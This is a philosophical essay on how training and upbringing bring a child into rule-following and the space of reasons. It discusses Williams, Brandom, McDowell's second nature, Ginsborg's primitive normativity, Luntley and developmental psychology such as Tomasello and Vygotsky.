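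On this view, the early lessons are normative because of their aim. Williams says that training differs from conditioning because it is meant to instil conformity with a practice and not just dispositions to respond, and Medina agrees. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, objects that this recognises the problem without solving it. The objection seems right, because the aim belongs to the teacher. A woman may want her dog to respect the sofa as her property, but the dog acquires only a tendency to stay off it. The teacher's gradual withdrawal of guidance does not distinguish training from conditioning either, since animal trainers also phase out their prompts.

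Still, Medina points to a difference that is easy to miss in the comparison with dogs. The father who teaches "red" is bound by the rule he teaches. If he calls a green sock red, he makes the same mistake his daughter would have made, and she may one day correct him. The experimenter doesn't peck, so he can't make the mistakes of the pigeon he trains. A child's trainers take part in the practice they are training her for, so she can join them as a participant if she becomes able to.

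### Brandom on rules, regularities and sanctions

Sellars, Williams and Medina all assume that the community already has norms to pass on. Robert Brandom, McDowell's colleague at Pittsburgh, asks in *Making It Explicit* (1994) what it is for a community to have norms. These norms cannot all be explicit rules, because each rule would then need another rule for applying it, which is Wittgenstein's regress. So the rules that people can state depend on norms that are implicit in what they do.

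But norms are not just regularities in what people do. Most drivers on a road may exceed the speed limit, but that does not make speeding correct. What people have done so far also fits many regularities, as the pupil's series did, and the regularities themselves do not determine which one people ought to continue.

Brandom therefore looks at how people treat one another's performances. In his example, members of a tribe may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree. The others might beat anyone who enters without one. An observer could describe the beatings without mentioning what anyone is allowed to do, and could compare them to an experimenter punishing an animal. The tribe might instead bar the offender from its weekly festival. The observer cannot describe that punishment without saying what the offender may and may not do, because breaking one norm has changed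 his standing under another. Conditioning has no equivalent, since the pigeon that pecks at green loses its grain but does not forfeit a right.

The most important statuses in a discursive practice, in which people make claims and ask for reasons, are commitments and entitlements. If a woman says that a sock is red, her listeners attribute to her a commitment to its being red, and so also to its being coloured. They may ask for her reasons, and if she has none they may decide that she was not entitled to make the claim. Brandom compares people in such a practice to players who keep score of one another's moves. A speaker need not have foreseen everything she has committed herself to. Brandom's example is the men who once enlisted by taking a coin from an army recruiter, sometimes without realising what it meant. What they had done depended on what others were then entitled to hold them to.

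The recruit is an imperfect model for the child. Both make moves before they know their significance, but the recruit already knew what obligations were, and he could understand his position the next morning, when someone explained it to him. The child also has to learn what obligations are.

Brandom's appeal to sanctions must allow for people punishing the wrong man. If the tribe bars someone who did show a leaf, he has not broken the norm. An act must then be incorrect because it *deserves* a sanction, and "deserves" is itself a normative word. Brandom accepts this and says that his account has norms all the way down. He also denies that the community as a whole has final authority over what is correct. Each person keeps score from his or her own point of view, and everyone together may still be wrong. He means this to avoid the fault that McDowell finds in appeals to communal agreement,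 which is that they leave the community itself nothing to be right or wrong about. But an account with norms all the way down cannot explain how a creature that begins without norms comes to have them. Brandom describes in detail the practice a child joins but says much less about how she comes to join it.

### Treating a parrot as a speaker

Suppose a pet parrot says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom uses a similar parrot as a test case for understanding. The owner thanks the parrot for the information, and scolds it for carelessness when it says the same of a lemon. By Williams's own principle, one person's say-so cannot make the parrot a speaker, so suppose the whole village joins in. The villagers ask the parrot whether the tomatoes are ripe and bar it from the festival when it misleads them. If standing were only a matter of how a community treats someone, the parrot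 would have it.

It is much more natural to say that the villagers are pretending or mistaken. They treat the parrot as committed to the tomato's being coloured, but if they ask it about this, it says "That's red" or nothing. When they ask for its reasons, they have to make them up themselves. After ten years they are still supplying both sides of the conversation. The parents of a child who says "kitty" also supply most of the conversation at first, but they have to supply less each month.

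Not everyone needs the courtesy of being treated as a speaker in order to be one. If a traveller meets people who mistake her speech for a kind of birdsong, she is still speaking. Whatever she owes to the people who taught her, she no longer depends on anyone continuing to extend that courtesy.

The Warwick lecturer asks what makes a pupil apt to respond to the courtesy. Some creatures respond to it and others don't, and it seems undeniable that the difference lies in the individuals. The lecturer infers that what others say cannot constitute a speaker's abilities, and that the individual's abilities, not the social setting, must set the stage for learning. This doesn't follow, because a status can have individual requirements and still come from other people. A judge needs to know the law, but her appointment makes her a judge. Some of what speakers do also depends on other people. When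 a small child says "I promise", whether she has promised depends partly on whether anyone is prepared to hold her to it. But no appointment could enable someone to see that an orange is not red. The community can give a learner the standing of someone who makes claims, but she needs abilities of her own to use it.

Luntley, in *Wittgenstein and the path of learning*, finds the problem in the assumptions that lead to the social view, namely that using words regularly involves a normative practice, that society constitutes its norms, and that learning consists in acquiring them. He defends an individualistic reading of Wittgenstein instead. Bakhurst notes that Luntley has also quoted with approval Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's complaint that Wittgenstein says nothing intelligible about how training could lead to learning in a creature without a mind. The same complaint can be made against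 Williams as long as she lets the child bring only what conditioning can work on. Cavell gives the adults' acceptance as much weight as Williams does, but he requires more of the child. According to Bax, he says that the child must be able to follow the adults naturally, for instance by laughing at what they laugh at and comforting what they comfort, and must want to follow them.

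## McDowell on upbringing as second nature

Villagers who all talk to a parrot as if it were a speaker are mistaken, even though they agree with one another. McDowell thinks an account of rules must allow for such shared mistakes. In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, McDowell (1984) argues that appeals to communal agreement cannot allow for them, and his later account of upbringing builds on that argument.

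### Keeping in step

People ordinarily think of meaning in what McDowell calls contractual terms. A child who learns the word "yellow" commits herself to calling some things yellow and not others if the question comes up, and doing otherwise would be unfaithful to what she learned. This supports another ordinary idea, that things are a certain way whether or not anyone looks into them. A lemon at the back of a dark cupboard is yellow even though nobody has judged its color. For that to be true, the meaning of "yellow" must already cover the lemon, even if speakers have not agreed that it does.

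The British philosopher Crispin Wright had read Wittgenstein as giving up the idea that meaning reaches ahead in this way. On Wright's reading, a speaker who relies only on her own understanding has no standard to meet, because whatever she sincerely and attentively calls yellow will seem to her to fit what she means. Other speakers appear to supply a standard, since her use can differ from theirs. But the community as a whole has no standard to meet either, because whatever its members agree to call yellow will seem to them to fit what they mean, and there are no other speakers whose use theirs could differ from.

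McDowell thinks that this conclusion discredits the view that leads to it. Suppose a new kind of street lamp makes a white car look yellow, and the whole town calls it yellow for a month. When someone finally sees the car in daylight, the townspeople will say that they were wrong. If being correct just meant agreeing with one another, they could say only that they used to agree on one word and now agree on another. As Bianchin explains McDowell's point, "this is yellow" would no longer differ from "the members of this community would call this yellow". It would be circular to reply that only agreement in good conditions counts, and that street lamps do not provide them. Good conditions for judging colours are those in which people tend to get colours right, and on this view "right" means only "in agreement".

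McDowell attacks the kind of agreement that an observer could describe without any notion of correctness, as a match between the noises people make. He doesn't deny that speakers of a language agree in some other way. When a critic in the *Investigations* asks whether human agreement decides what is true, Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that what they say is true or false. McDowell describes such speakers as capable of "a meeting of minds".

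### Rails and signposts

If agreement cannot make an answer right, the rule may seem to do so by itself. McDowell traces this impression to the assumption behind the regress of interpretations, that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Someone who keeps that assumption, but cannot accept that every answer fits the rule, will want an interpretation that needs no further interpreting. The rule then seems like rails extending into the distance, or like a machine too rigid to go wrong. Against this picture, Wittgenstein remarked that even God could settle a mathematical question only by mathematics. If the picture were right, an all-knowing God could see whether 777 occurs in the decimal expansion of π without doing any mathematics.

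The picture also makes learning a matter of luck, because a pupil would have to guess the interpretation that settles everything. Guessing the one his teacher had in mind would be at best what McDowell calls a "fortunate contingency".

McDowell thinks we can avoid both the paradox and the machine by giving up the assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Against Kripke, he argues that Wittgenstein gave it up too, in the same section that states the paradox. On this view, a walker trained to use signposts can see from the signpost which way to go, while someone from a place without signposts would see only a painted board. Her training has changed her so that she doesn't need an interpretation to follow it.

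An observer could also say that the sight of painted wood makes her legs turn. McDowell does not dispute such descriptions, but he thinks they lie below Wittgenstein's bedrock. At bedrock the walker follows the sign, and she can get that right or wrong. Philosophers who look below bedrock for something to support it find only movements and noises, which are neither correct nor incorrect. If McDowell is right, a description of training purely in terms of stimulus and response could be complete in its own terms and still leave out what the learner had learned.

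McGinn, in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*, takes seriously the objection that McDowell has brought back the platonism Wittgenstein meant to expose. McDowell holds that "yellow" covers the lemon in the cupboard whatever anybody says about it, which sounds much like the platonist picture of rules as rails. McGinn concludes that he misrepresents Wittgenstein's remarks, though she does not think this forces readers back to communal agreement. McDowell's defence is that although the pattern does not depend on anyone's verdict, nobody could grasp it or be bound by it outside a custom of using the word. In *Mind and World* (1994), he extends this defence from words to reasons in general.

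### Reasons that are there anyway

Natural scientists explain an event by bringing it under laws, as when an astronomer explains an eclipse. McDowell calls what they explain in this way the realm of law. When we say that a woman took her umbrella because she thought it would rain, we explain her action differently, by presenting it as reasonable. Philosophers who think that nature is nothing but the realm of law must then say where reasons belong. *Human Nature*, Wright's (1996) review of McDowell's book, sets out the choices as McDowell sees them. Bald naturalists try to show that talk of reasons is about something in the realm of law, or at least requires nothing beyond it. Rampant platonists agree that nature contains only what falls under laws, but they put reasons outside nature.

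McDowell thinks that rampant platonism, on which the space of reasons has nothing to do with human life, makes it a mystery how any animal could respond to a reason. We would need some faculty from outside the animal kingdom. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, adds that if reason were alien to us, it would be hard to see how we could be answerable to it, and so at fault for failing to do what it required.

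McDowell calls his own view naturalised platonism. He holds that reasons are "there anyway", whether or not a particular person can see them, but that they are essentially the kind of thing a human upbringing can open someone's eyes to. Bianchin develops a comparison with colours that makes this combination look less strange. A tomato is red even when nobody is looking at it, but only creatures with suitable eyesight can see that it is red, and it makes no sense to ask what colour it is from the point of view of a mind with no senses. Similarly, McDowell thinks one person's pain is a reason for another to stop hurting him even if she has never recognised it as one, but that only someone with a suitable upbringing can recognise it as a reason.

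McDowell rejects the assumption, shared by bald naturalists and rampant platonists, that nature contains nothing but the realm of law. Human beings naturally grow up, and growing up includes learning to speak, argue and act for reasons. He uses the German word *Bildung* for the upbringing that brings this about. It develops some of the potentialities the child was born with, without adding any non-animal ingredient.

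Most of this upbringing is learning a language. McDowell describes a language as a store of what earlier generations learned about what is a reason for what. A child who learns the phrase "by accident" also learns that people blame someone less for knocking over a cup than for throwing it, and she can then use this distinction to defend herself. She did not have to work it out alone, because her family had inherited it and passed it on to her.

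### Learning to share

McDowell models upbringing on Aristotle's account of how people become good. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates whether virtue comes by teaching, by practice or by nature. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, points out that Aristotle in effect accepts all three answers, since people are born able to become good and do so through a practice in which they gradually learn to give reasons. McDowell follows the interpretation of the classicist Myles Burnyeat, who says that a learner begins with "the that" and goes on to "the why". She first learns *that* certain actions are fine and others shameful, and later understands *why*.

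A three-year-old girl has a bag of cherries, and her father tells her to share them with her cousin, who has none. She reluctantly hands over one cherry, and her father is pleased. For about a year she shares when he is watching. At five she shares at nursery without being asked, and is indignant with a boy who doesn't. By now she has "the that", but she applies it clumsily. She presses half her sandwich on a friend who has just had lunch, and expects half of another friend's birthday present. "He isn't hungry," her father says, or "It's his birthday." At eight, on a cold walk, she lends a glove to a boy who has lost both of his. Nobody has ever talked to her about sharing gloves. When her father asks why she did, she says the boy's hands were cold.

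Her answer mentions neither her father nor a rule. McDowell would say that the boy's cold hands were a reason to help him before she noticed them, and would have been one even if she had walked past. Her upbringing made her able to see this reason; it did not create it. Someone who thinks correctness is agreement would say the boy's need is a reason because the people around her treat it as one. A rampant platonist would say it is a reason independently of human life, and that it is only by luck that she can recognize it.

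The girl has gone by what makes sharing worth doing. She has not gone by resemblance, as the pigeon did with new colours, since a glove is not much like a cherry. This also lets her see when not to share, as when a classmate wants her answers in a spelling test. Aristotle distinguished a state that merely accords with the right rule from one that involves having the rule. Schuringa compares this to Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. It is also close to the difference between fitting a rule and following one.

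The training shapes what the girl wants as well as what she thinks. If it goes well, she does not conclude that she ought to lend the glove and then struggle against her wish to keep it. Aristotle draws a comparison with beginners in a subject, who can put its statements in the right order but do not yet know them, because the statements have to become second nature, and that takes time.

McDowell adds that no list of rules could replace what she acquires. He treats the virtues as a single sensitivity to what a situation requires, which Aristotle called practical wisdom. This fits an observation by Susan Wolf, which Schuringa uses, that generous and brave people both need to know what is important. A generous person has to judge when giving matters, and a brave person has to judge when something matters enough to justify the danger.

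But an upbringing can go wrong without seeming to. McDowell concedes that any second nature of this sort, virtuous or not, will seem to its possessor to open his eyes to reasons. Suppose a boy grows up among people who think it shameful to share food with children from certain families. When he refuses a hungry child from one of those families, he will say why, and he will feel that he is seeing something real. McDowell says the difference is that the reasons a virtuous person seems to see really are reasons. That is a real difference, but neither the boy nor the virtuous person can tell who is right from how clearly they seem to see.

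### Whether reasons learned from a tradition can be objective

McDowell thinks people can criticise their own upbringing, though only with standards it gave them. He borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of knowledge as a ship that its crew must repair at sea, relying on some planks while they replace others. The boy already counts hunger as a reason when his own friends are hungry. He may come to see that the child he sent away was hungry too, and that nobody has told him why this should matter less. McDowell says anyone with a trained practical intellect has a standing obligation to reflect in this way.

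Bianchin does not think this is enough. On his reading, McDowell takes reasons to consist of thoughts, which people can grasp only by taking part in a custom. But customs differ and change, so the reasons a person can have depend on where and when she grew up. Someone with the concepts of red and yellow but not of orange can have no reason to believe that a chair is orange, and she can't even describe the fact that she is missing. Bianchin's harder case is a dispute between someone who sees a foetus as a person and someone who sees it as a collection of cells. If each sees what their upbringing makes visible, neither can argue the other into seeing differently. Each can only hope that the other's sensibility will change, and Bianchin thinks that such a change would be more like a sudden shift in how one sees a picture than like learning something. He also doubts that McDowell can distinguish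 moral reasons from good manners, since people acquire both by upbringing.

Part of this objection confuses how we come to know of something with what it depends on. A radiologist needs years of training to see a fracture in a cloudy X-ray, but the bone is broken whether or not she has been trained. Bianchin also goes too far when he concludes that nobody can have a reason against her own practices. People take part in many practices at once, and the boy's reason for changing how he treats other children came from how he treats his friends. Wittgenstein's claim that we follow rules "blindly" also leaves room for the deliberation of Aristotle's wise person, because we can later question a rule we followed blindly. For example, a walker who follows a signpost blindly today can wonder tomorrow whether it stands in the wrong place.

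The comparison with the radiologist is too favourable to McDowell, however. A surgeon can check the radiologist's verdict by looking at the bone, but the only way to check whether another person's hunger is a reason is to think about it with the help of some upbringing. McDowell can instead point out that criticism sometimes makes people give up a view for reasons they can state. That is weaker evidence of objectivity than a surgeon has, though it's the only kind available for many things that people are sure of.

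Bianchin suggests that McDowell should repair his account by no longer treating reasons as thoughts we have to grasp, and by taking the content of words and concepts to lie in the things they refer to. Upbringing would then teach us to recognise those things, but would no longer help determine what the reasons are. This would protect the objectivity of reasons, but it would also loosen their tie to human upbringing. That tie was McDowell's answer to the rampant platonist, so he would need another one.

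Schuringa points out that McDowell sometimes uses "second nature" for practical wisdom and sometimes for the ethical outlook of a particular culture. There can be rival outlooks, but practical wisdom is not one of them. Schuringa's example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book on the Crow people of North America. Traditional Crow life centred on success in war. One way to show courage was "counting coups", which involved claiming enemy territory and being ready to die there rather than give it up. When white settlement ended this kind of war, nothing a Crow warrior did could count as counting coups any longer. In Lear's reconstruction, their chief, Plenty Coups, learned in a dream that he must become a chickadee, someone with the courage to listen to difficult messages. He came to recommend a way of life centred on education. Schuringa argues that the chief's outlook changed completely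 while his practical wisdom stayed the same, and that he needed this wisdom to move from one outlook to the other.

Lear was reconstructing what the chief may have thought, so the case is better evidence of what is possible than of what happened. But if such a case is possible, a traditional upbringing can give someone an ability that outlives the tradition, and Bianchin is wrong to suppose that a person's reasons can't extend beyond her tradition's.

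### Whether a second nature must keep changing

McDowell took the idea of *Bildung* from German philosophy, where its meaning was less settled. Bianchin quotes Hegel's description of it as a laborious emergence from unreflective life that enables people to support and refute a general conception with reasons. The essay *Unbounded Naturalism* places *Mind and World* in this German tradition and says that English-speaking readers have paid little attention to its account of development.

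Some philosophers who start from Hegel object that McDowell makes second nature seem like something a child acquires once and then keeps. They hold that it exists only as long as people keep reworking it. They use one of his own arguments against him. McDowell denies that anyone can step outside human concepts to compare them with the world, yet describing how an animal enters the space of reasons seems to require just such an outside view, one that takes in both that space and what lies beyond it. Adults who describe a baby as not yet a reasoner are using their own concepts, which they revise as they learn more about babies and themselves.

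These critics also point out that teaching changes the teacher. A father who tells his daughter to share her cherries may have to explain why he needn't share his car, and may find he has no good answer. Initiation also continues after childhood. A woman who teaches herself the piano at fifty, for example, is working towards an ability she cannot yet fully imagine.

McDowell can accept most of this, since he already says that people ought to keep criticising their standards. But he has reason to resist the claim that change itself is essential. People have added small numbers in the same way for centuries, and they are following rules just as much as people whose customs are changing rapidly. A practice may have to stay open to criticism without having to change each time somebody criticises it.

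Hegel also thought that reason exists outside individuals, in institutions such as the law. Bakhurst, a former student of McDowell's, considers whether McDowell can say the same of second nature. McDowell usually treats it as something that individuals have, and he is wary of the social version because he expects it to lead back to the view that a community confers authority on its norms. Bakhurst thinks that McDowell can accept the social version without accepting that view. A child grows up among signposts, coins, calendars and courts, which people made for reasons, and she learns some of those reasons by learning to use the things. The community can still be wrong, as when a court that exists to do justice gives an unjust verdict. McDowell's account of language already partly commits him to the social version, because he treats language as a store of earlier people's reasons that exists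 before any particular child learns to speak.

### Why McDowell offers no theory

McDowell deliberately says little in *Mind and World* about how an upbringing works. He does not describe its stages or say when a child first responds to a reason. He writes that "naturalised platonism" is only shorthand for a "reminder", not a label for a piece of constructive philosophy. Everyone knows that adults bring up children, and that most children come to be able to say why they did something. In his view, philosophers find this puzzling only because they have accepted a picture of nature with nothing but laws in it. In *Experiencing the World*, a lecture on the same themes, McDowell says that people with the anxiety he has in mind usually do not clearly understand what is bothering them. They may think they are worried about whether we really know things, when the trouble is how a thought could be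 about the world at all. He wants to find and remove the assumption that causes the worry, because a theory that accepted it would only keep the worry going.

Tumulty explains why a sketch is enough for this purpose. To answer the charge that he makes reason supernatural, McDowell needs only one plausible way in which an ordinary human being could acquire it. Children do learn to speak, so they must be born able to learn. If learning to speak is how they come to respond to reasons, they need no supernatural help. McDowell can therefore answer the charge without explaining in detail how children learn.

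McDowell allows some questions about how reason arises. In a footnote he calls it a good question how animals with reason evolved, though he thinks it comes very close to the questions he wants to get rid of. Tumulty adds some good questions about individual children, such as the order in which they acquire certain concepts, or whether extra teaching can make up for a weak ability to learn language. But McDowell rejects a story that starts with a creature described wholly in terms of laws and adds social prodding until reasons appear.

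The philosopher David Forman objects that Aristotle's model produces the anxiety it is supposed to relieve. McDowell wants upbringing to result in people who can make up their own minds. But adults give a child her habits before she can object to them, so it is fair to ask why her later sense of what matters is anything more than their preferences. McDowell can partly answer this. He thinks of freedom as responding to reasons, which people can do even though others have influenced them. The girl with the cherries can do it even against the father who taught her. At fifteen she may tell him, correctly, that he is being mean to a neighbour.

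This answer removes only part of the difficulty, because Aristotle's pupils can already talk. When the father said "He isn't hungry", his daughter understood him and knew he was giving her a reason. Aristotle explains how an upbringing improves a mind that already responds to reasons. McDowell uses that explanation as a model for how a child comes to have such a mind at all, but it doesn't explain the earliest steps, when nobody can yet tell her anything.

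His refusal is therefore fair if a critic demands that he build reasons out of conditioned responses, since he has argued that nobody can do this and nobody needs to. But one can be curious about upbringing without making that demand. Suppose a family raises a baby and a puppy in the same house. They talk to both, praise both and scold both, and after four years only the child asks why. The reminder that this is normal does not explain the difference. McDowell would point to the potentialities that human beings are born with. He once wrote that they are born mere animals, but he withdrew that description after the philosopher Sebastian Rödl objected to it. The more he counts among those potentialities, the less upbringing has to achieve, and he never says how much each contributes.

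## What a child must bring to training

If a baby comes to ask for reasons and a puppy never does, the baby must have brought something to the training that the puppy did not. In *Brandom Beleaguered*, Fodor and Lepore (2007) complain that Wittgenstein does not explain how training could work on a creature that does not already have a mind.

Fodor and Lepore make the remark in passing, while arguing against Brandom. Some philosophers hold that thoughts get their content from the words of a public language. If so, Fodor and Lepore reason, we must be able to describe how a child learns her first language without mentioning anything she believes, guesses or observes. We could not say that she notices people calling lemons yellow and concludes that she should too, because noticing and concluding are already kinds of thinking. Fodor and Lepore know of no philosopher who has described this learning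 without such verbs. Without them, we could say only that the smiles of the father who teaches "red" make his daughter produce a sound more often, and we could not tell from that when the sound began to mean anything.

Fodor also argued that nobody can learn a new concept. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, sets out the argument in four steps. Learning a concept is a rational process, unlike getting one by swallowing a pill or hitting one's head. The only plausible rational process is forming a hypothesis and testing it. To learn the concept *green*, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to green things, but she can't entertain that hypothesis unless she already has the concept. So she can't learn it. Thornton points out that the argument doesn't depend on Fodor's theory of a language of thought in the brain. But its second step looks doubtful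 for anything learned by practice. A toddler learning to walk isn't testing hypotheses about walking, but her progress isn't like swallowing a pill either.

### How practising one thing can teach another

Practice raises its own difficulty, which Luntley presents as a dilemma in *Training, Training, Training*. If Wittgenstein's word "training" covers everything in an upbringing, the trainee already understands a good deal, so the training cannot explain how she came to understand anything. If the word means conditioning, as Luntley thinks it does, Wittgenstein's description does not explain why only some creatures conditioned to use words come to understand them.

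Luntley thinks the same puzzle comes up with any skill. Someone who can't yet do a thing can't learn it by repeating it, so she has to repeat something else, and it is not obvious why that should help.

His main example is the top-spin forehand in tennis, for which the player strokes upwards as the racquet meets the ball. Telling a beginner to hit a hundred of them does not help. The coach has her place her leading foot so that she stands side-on to the ball, and lean into the shot. She repeats this until she no longer has to think about her feet, which frees her to notice how the stroke itself feels and to start practising that. Eventually she can hit a good forehand with her feet in the wrong place, so the footwork was something she practised in order to learn the stroke, and not simply one part of it to which she added the others.

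Luntley describes something similar in archery. A beginner concentrates on keeping her shoulders low, which makes her draw the bow with her back muscles rather than her arm. After enough repetition, she becomes aware of those muscles and can use them whatever position her shoulders are in. She also learns to recognize a bad shot before the arrow lands.

On this account, conscious attention takes the learner from the first activity to the second. She can attend to slightly more than she has mastered. If she could attend only to what she had mastered, she would never learn anything new. If she could attend to anything, it would be hard to see why learning takes so long. This gives Luntley an answer to Fodor, because a person can notice a new feeling in her back without forming a hypothesis about it.

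Luntley holds that a person can attend to something before she has any concept of it. It is fair to suspect that attention already requires concepts, and Luntley admits that his tennis players and archers have plenty of them and know what they are trying to learn. But his claim seems right, since a baby can stare at a moth without knowing what sort of thing it is.

A tennis player learning a stroke feels a dozen new things in her arm and shoulder, and only some of them belong to a good stroke. If she finds out which by hearing the coach shout "Yes!", then reward selects them, as when an experimenter teaches a pigeon to turn in a circle by rewarding first a quarter turn and then a half. If she picks them out because they are what she was after, she already has some idea of the stroke. The University of Warwick's *some extra thoughts re 'training'*, a handout for a philosophy course, leaves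 this problem unresolved. Attention may explain how a learner grasps something she has no concept of, but not how she gets the sense that what she is doing is *right*.

Luntley would reply that human attention is more than the mechanism a predator uses to track its prey. He describes it as a restless inquisitiveness that makes the learner look for patterns and produce some of her own. He finds support in section 208, where the teacher sometimes lets the pupil go his own way. The pupil must therefore have had a way of his own before anyone corrected him. When a teacher points at a stone, she directs attention the child already has. Luntley compares the teacher to a parent who runs behind a child's bicycle with a hand on the saddle, helping the child find her balance but unable to balance for her.

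These observations about children are good, but a learner who is looking for patterns worth continuing is already close to thinking that there is a right way to continue them. Luntley explains how new abilities can grow out of old ones, but not how a learner acquires the first ability that she could see herself as exercising well or badly.

### A sense of how to go on

The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg proposes a simpler sense of "right" that a beginner could have. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos the way children learn to count by ones, by listening to other people and joining in. The child cannot add. One day she gets to 40 and says "42" without hesitating, and somebody asks whether she should have said "43" instead. She has no rule to cite, and she may have no idea what going from 40 to 42 has in common with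 going from 38 to 40. Still, the question puzzles her, and she insists that 42 comes next.

Ginsborg takes this insistence at face value. The child regards "42" as appropriate after what she has said so far, without first recognising a rule that it fits. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. In another of her examples, a child who does not yet have the concept *green* sorts toys into boxes and takes the green spoon to belong with the other green things, but not the blue one.

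A parrot can learn to say "green" at the right moments. Its training explains why it says "green" and not "grün". Its nature explains why it goes on to say "green" of a green apple, even if its trainer showed it only inedible things. Ginsborg thinks training and nature explain what the child does in the same way. The child finds "42" appropriate because her nature leads her to say it, so her sense of what is appropriate is not a further cause of her saying it. She differs from the parrot in having an attitude to her own performance, which Ginsborg assumes the parrot lacks.

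Ginsborg argues that it would not be enough to describe the child, more cautiously, as merely feeling that she is going on in the same way as before. The child would also have to think that she ought to go on in the same way. That would be a rule, and Kripke's sceptic could then ask what she had meant by "same".

Ginsborg uses her idea to answer that sceptic. She argues that, given the answers someone has already given, she ought to answer "125" to "68 + 57", whatever she meant by "+" in the past, just as the child ought to say "42" next. The sceptic assumed that nobody can be sure of this unless she first knows what she meant. Ginsborg thinks people don't normally doubt it. If a child counts by twos to 40 and asks what comes next, any adult will tell her "42" without asking which rule she has in mind.

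That is true of adults, but Wittgenstein's pupil would find "1004" just as fitting after "1000", and in a town full of people like him any adult would say the same. So the sense that a step is appropriate does not show which step is appropriate. But it does allow the pupil to be mistaken in a way the pigeon cannot be, because he takes himself to be doing the right thing, and his teacher can disagree with that.

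Ginsborg admits that she cannot conclusively rule out that the child is only looking forward to an adult's approval, or that she already grasps the rule "add two" and can't put it into words. Ginsborg prefers her own description mainly because it helps against the sceptic, but she also gives a reason concerning learning. If the child who sorts toys already grasps *green*, sorting only shows that she has the concept and doesn't teach it to her. If she is merely like the parrot, it is hard to see how any amount of sorting would bring her closer to the concept.

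Thornton doubts that there is a middle position between these two descriptions. If the child has no conception of what she is doing, it is unclear how she could be trying to get it right, or how she differs from someone whose behaviour merely fits a rule. The philosopher Julia Tanney is willing to accept this. If someone who knew nothing about Rubik's Cube produced a solved one in a contest, she says, we would not refuse her the prize. Suppose instead that the child has a modest, local conception, which she can express only by showing what goes with what. For example, she might put bright green bricks together but be baffled by bottle glass. Thornton finds this more believable, and he thinks it helps to explain how children move from simple concepts to more general ones. But a child with even a local conception is already in the space of reasons, so that conception can't explain how she got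 there.

Ginsborg can resist the second half of Thornton's objection. A child who takes the blue spoon back out of the box, unprompted, treats her earlier act as a mistake. We may call that a conception, but she need not be able to justify it or infer anything from it, and "space of reasons" originally referred to those abilities. The objection does show that primitive normativity is not a starting point free of all norms. Ginsborg says so herself, since she never set out to derive norms from behaviour alone. The child brings the sense of appropriateness with her, and Ginsborg does not say where it comes from.

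### Whether an animal becomes a thinker

In *Education and Autonomy* (2016), Sebastian Rödl argues that a human child is a rational being from the beginning. Her upbringing develops a power she already has, just as a newborn kitten already belongs to a sighted species before its eyes open. On this view, there is no passage from animal to thinker to explain. Rödl therefore thinks it is wrong to start as Luntley and Ginsborg do, with a child who is not yet a full thinker, and ask what she has that other trained creatures lack.

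Moll and Kern (2020), a psychologist and a philosopher, develop a similar view in more detail in *Learning from another*. They criticise what they call additive accounts, on which a child learns as other animals do but has some extra capacity. Some theorists say this is a capacity for general knowledge. A bee can inform other bees that there is nectar over there now, but not that there is usually nectar to the north-west. Others say it is a capacity to learn through another person whom one identifies with or trusts, or a capacity to reflect on what one knows and how one knows it. Moll and Kern ask where the extra capacity comes from, since it can't be a product of human learning if it is supposed to explain what makes human learning special. They conclude that there is no separate capacity. In their view, human beings live self-consciously, human learning is how such a life matures, and the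 general, personal and reflective features of that learning are aspects of one thing.

An additive theorist can break the circle by saying that the extra capacity is not learned. A readiness to learn from other people might develop without lessons, as teeth do. Once present, the capacity may still change everything else about how the child learns, as Moll and Kern believe, even if the child at first lacked it.

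The phrase "rational from the start" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. Aristotle distinguished someone who is able to learn something, as a baby is able to learn Greek, from someone who has learned it but is not using it, such as a sleeping Athenian who knows Greek. In the weaker sense, a newborn is rational because she is able to become a reasoner. McDowell can agree with that, but we still want to know how she becomes one. In the stronger sense, she already has the capacity to reason and is not yet using it, and it is hard to think of anything in a newborn's behaviour that supports this claim. Rödl's view is most persuasive as a warning that someone who thinks of a baby as a mere animal may fail to see that she is already trying to make sense of the people who handle her.

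Bakhurst agrees with Rödl that "training", especially as Williams uses the word, is a poor description of what goes on between babies and their parents. But he keeps McDowell's idea that upbringing turns children into people who think and act for reasons, and explains differently how this happens. In his account, the child is active in creating the relationships with other people that later make it possible for her to learn a language.

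Bakhurst draws on psychologists such as Michael Tomasello, who has compared young children with apes for decades. Tomasello distinguishes joint intentionality from collective intentionality. Two people share joint intentionality while they do something together, such as rolling a ball back and forth, and it appears around a child's first birthday. Collective intentionality involves the conventions of a group, or what "we" do, and children are not comfortable with it until they are about three. Bakhurst infers that a child already has some ability with norms when adults begin to teach her the group's customs. By then she has spent two years doing things together with adults, and training is only one of the ways she learns.

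Bakhurst thinks McDowell and Tomasello mean different things by "intention", so they may be less awkward allies than they seem. McDowell says that children can't act intentionally until they enter the space of reasons, while Tomasello credits babies and apes with intentions. But Tomasello requires only that a creature can solve problems by representing possible actions and their results, whereas McDowell requires thoughts made up of concepts and an awareness of oneself as thinking them. A chimpanzee could have intentions in Tomasello's sense without having them in McDowell's.

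Bakhurst's version has the advantage of naming stages that psychologists can look for. It also describes a less dramatic change in the child than McDowell's early phrase about mere animals suggested, and attributes less of that change to language.

### Reaching, pointing and looking together

The oldest of these stages comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934). He describes a baby who reaches for an object too far away. Her hand stays in the air, and her fingers make grasping movements. At this point she is only trying to get the object. Her mother takes the movement as a request and fetches the object for her. After this has happened a number of times, the baby starts to direct the movement at her mother, and it gets smaller because she no longer needs to strain towards the object. The failed grasp has become a gesture, and her mother understood it as one before she did.

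The mother here treats the child's reach with the sort of courtesy that Williams describes for first words. But Vygotsky's account of development was not the result of an experiment, and he may have been wrong that pointing begins as grasping. In *The origin of pointing* (2019), O'Madagain, Kachel and Strickland found that children and adults who point at something angle their fingers as if to touch it, which suggests that pointing comes from touching instead. Vygotsky's claim that a gesture gets its use from other people's responses could still be true even if he was wrong about grasping.

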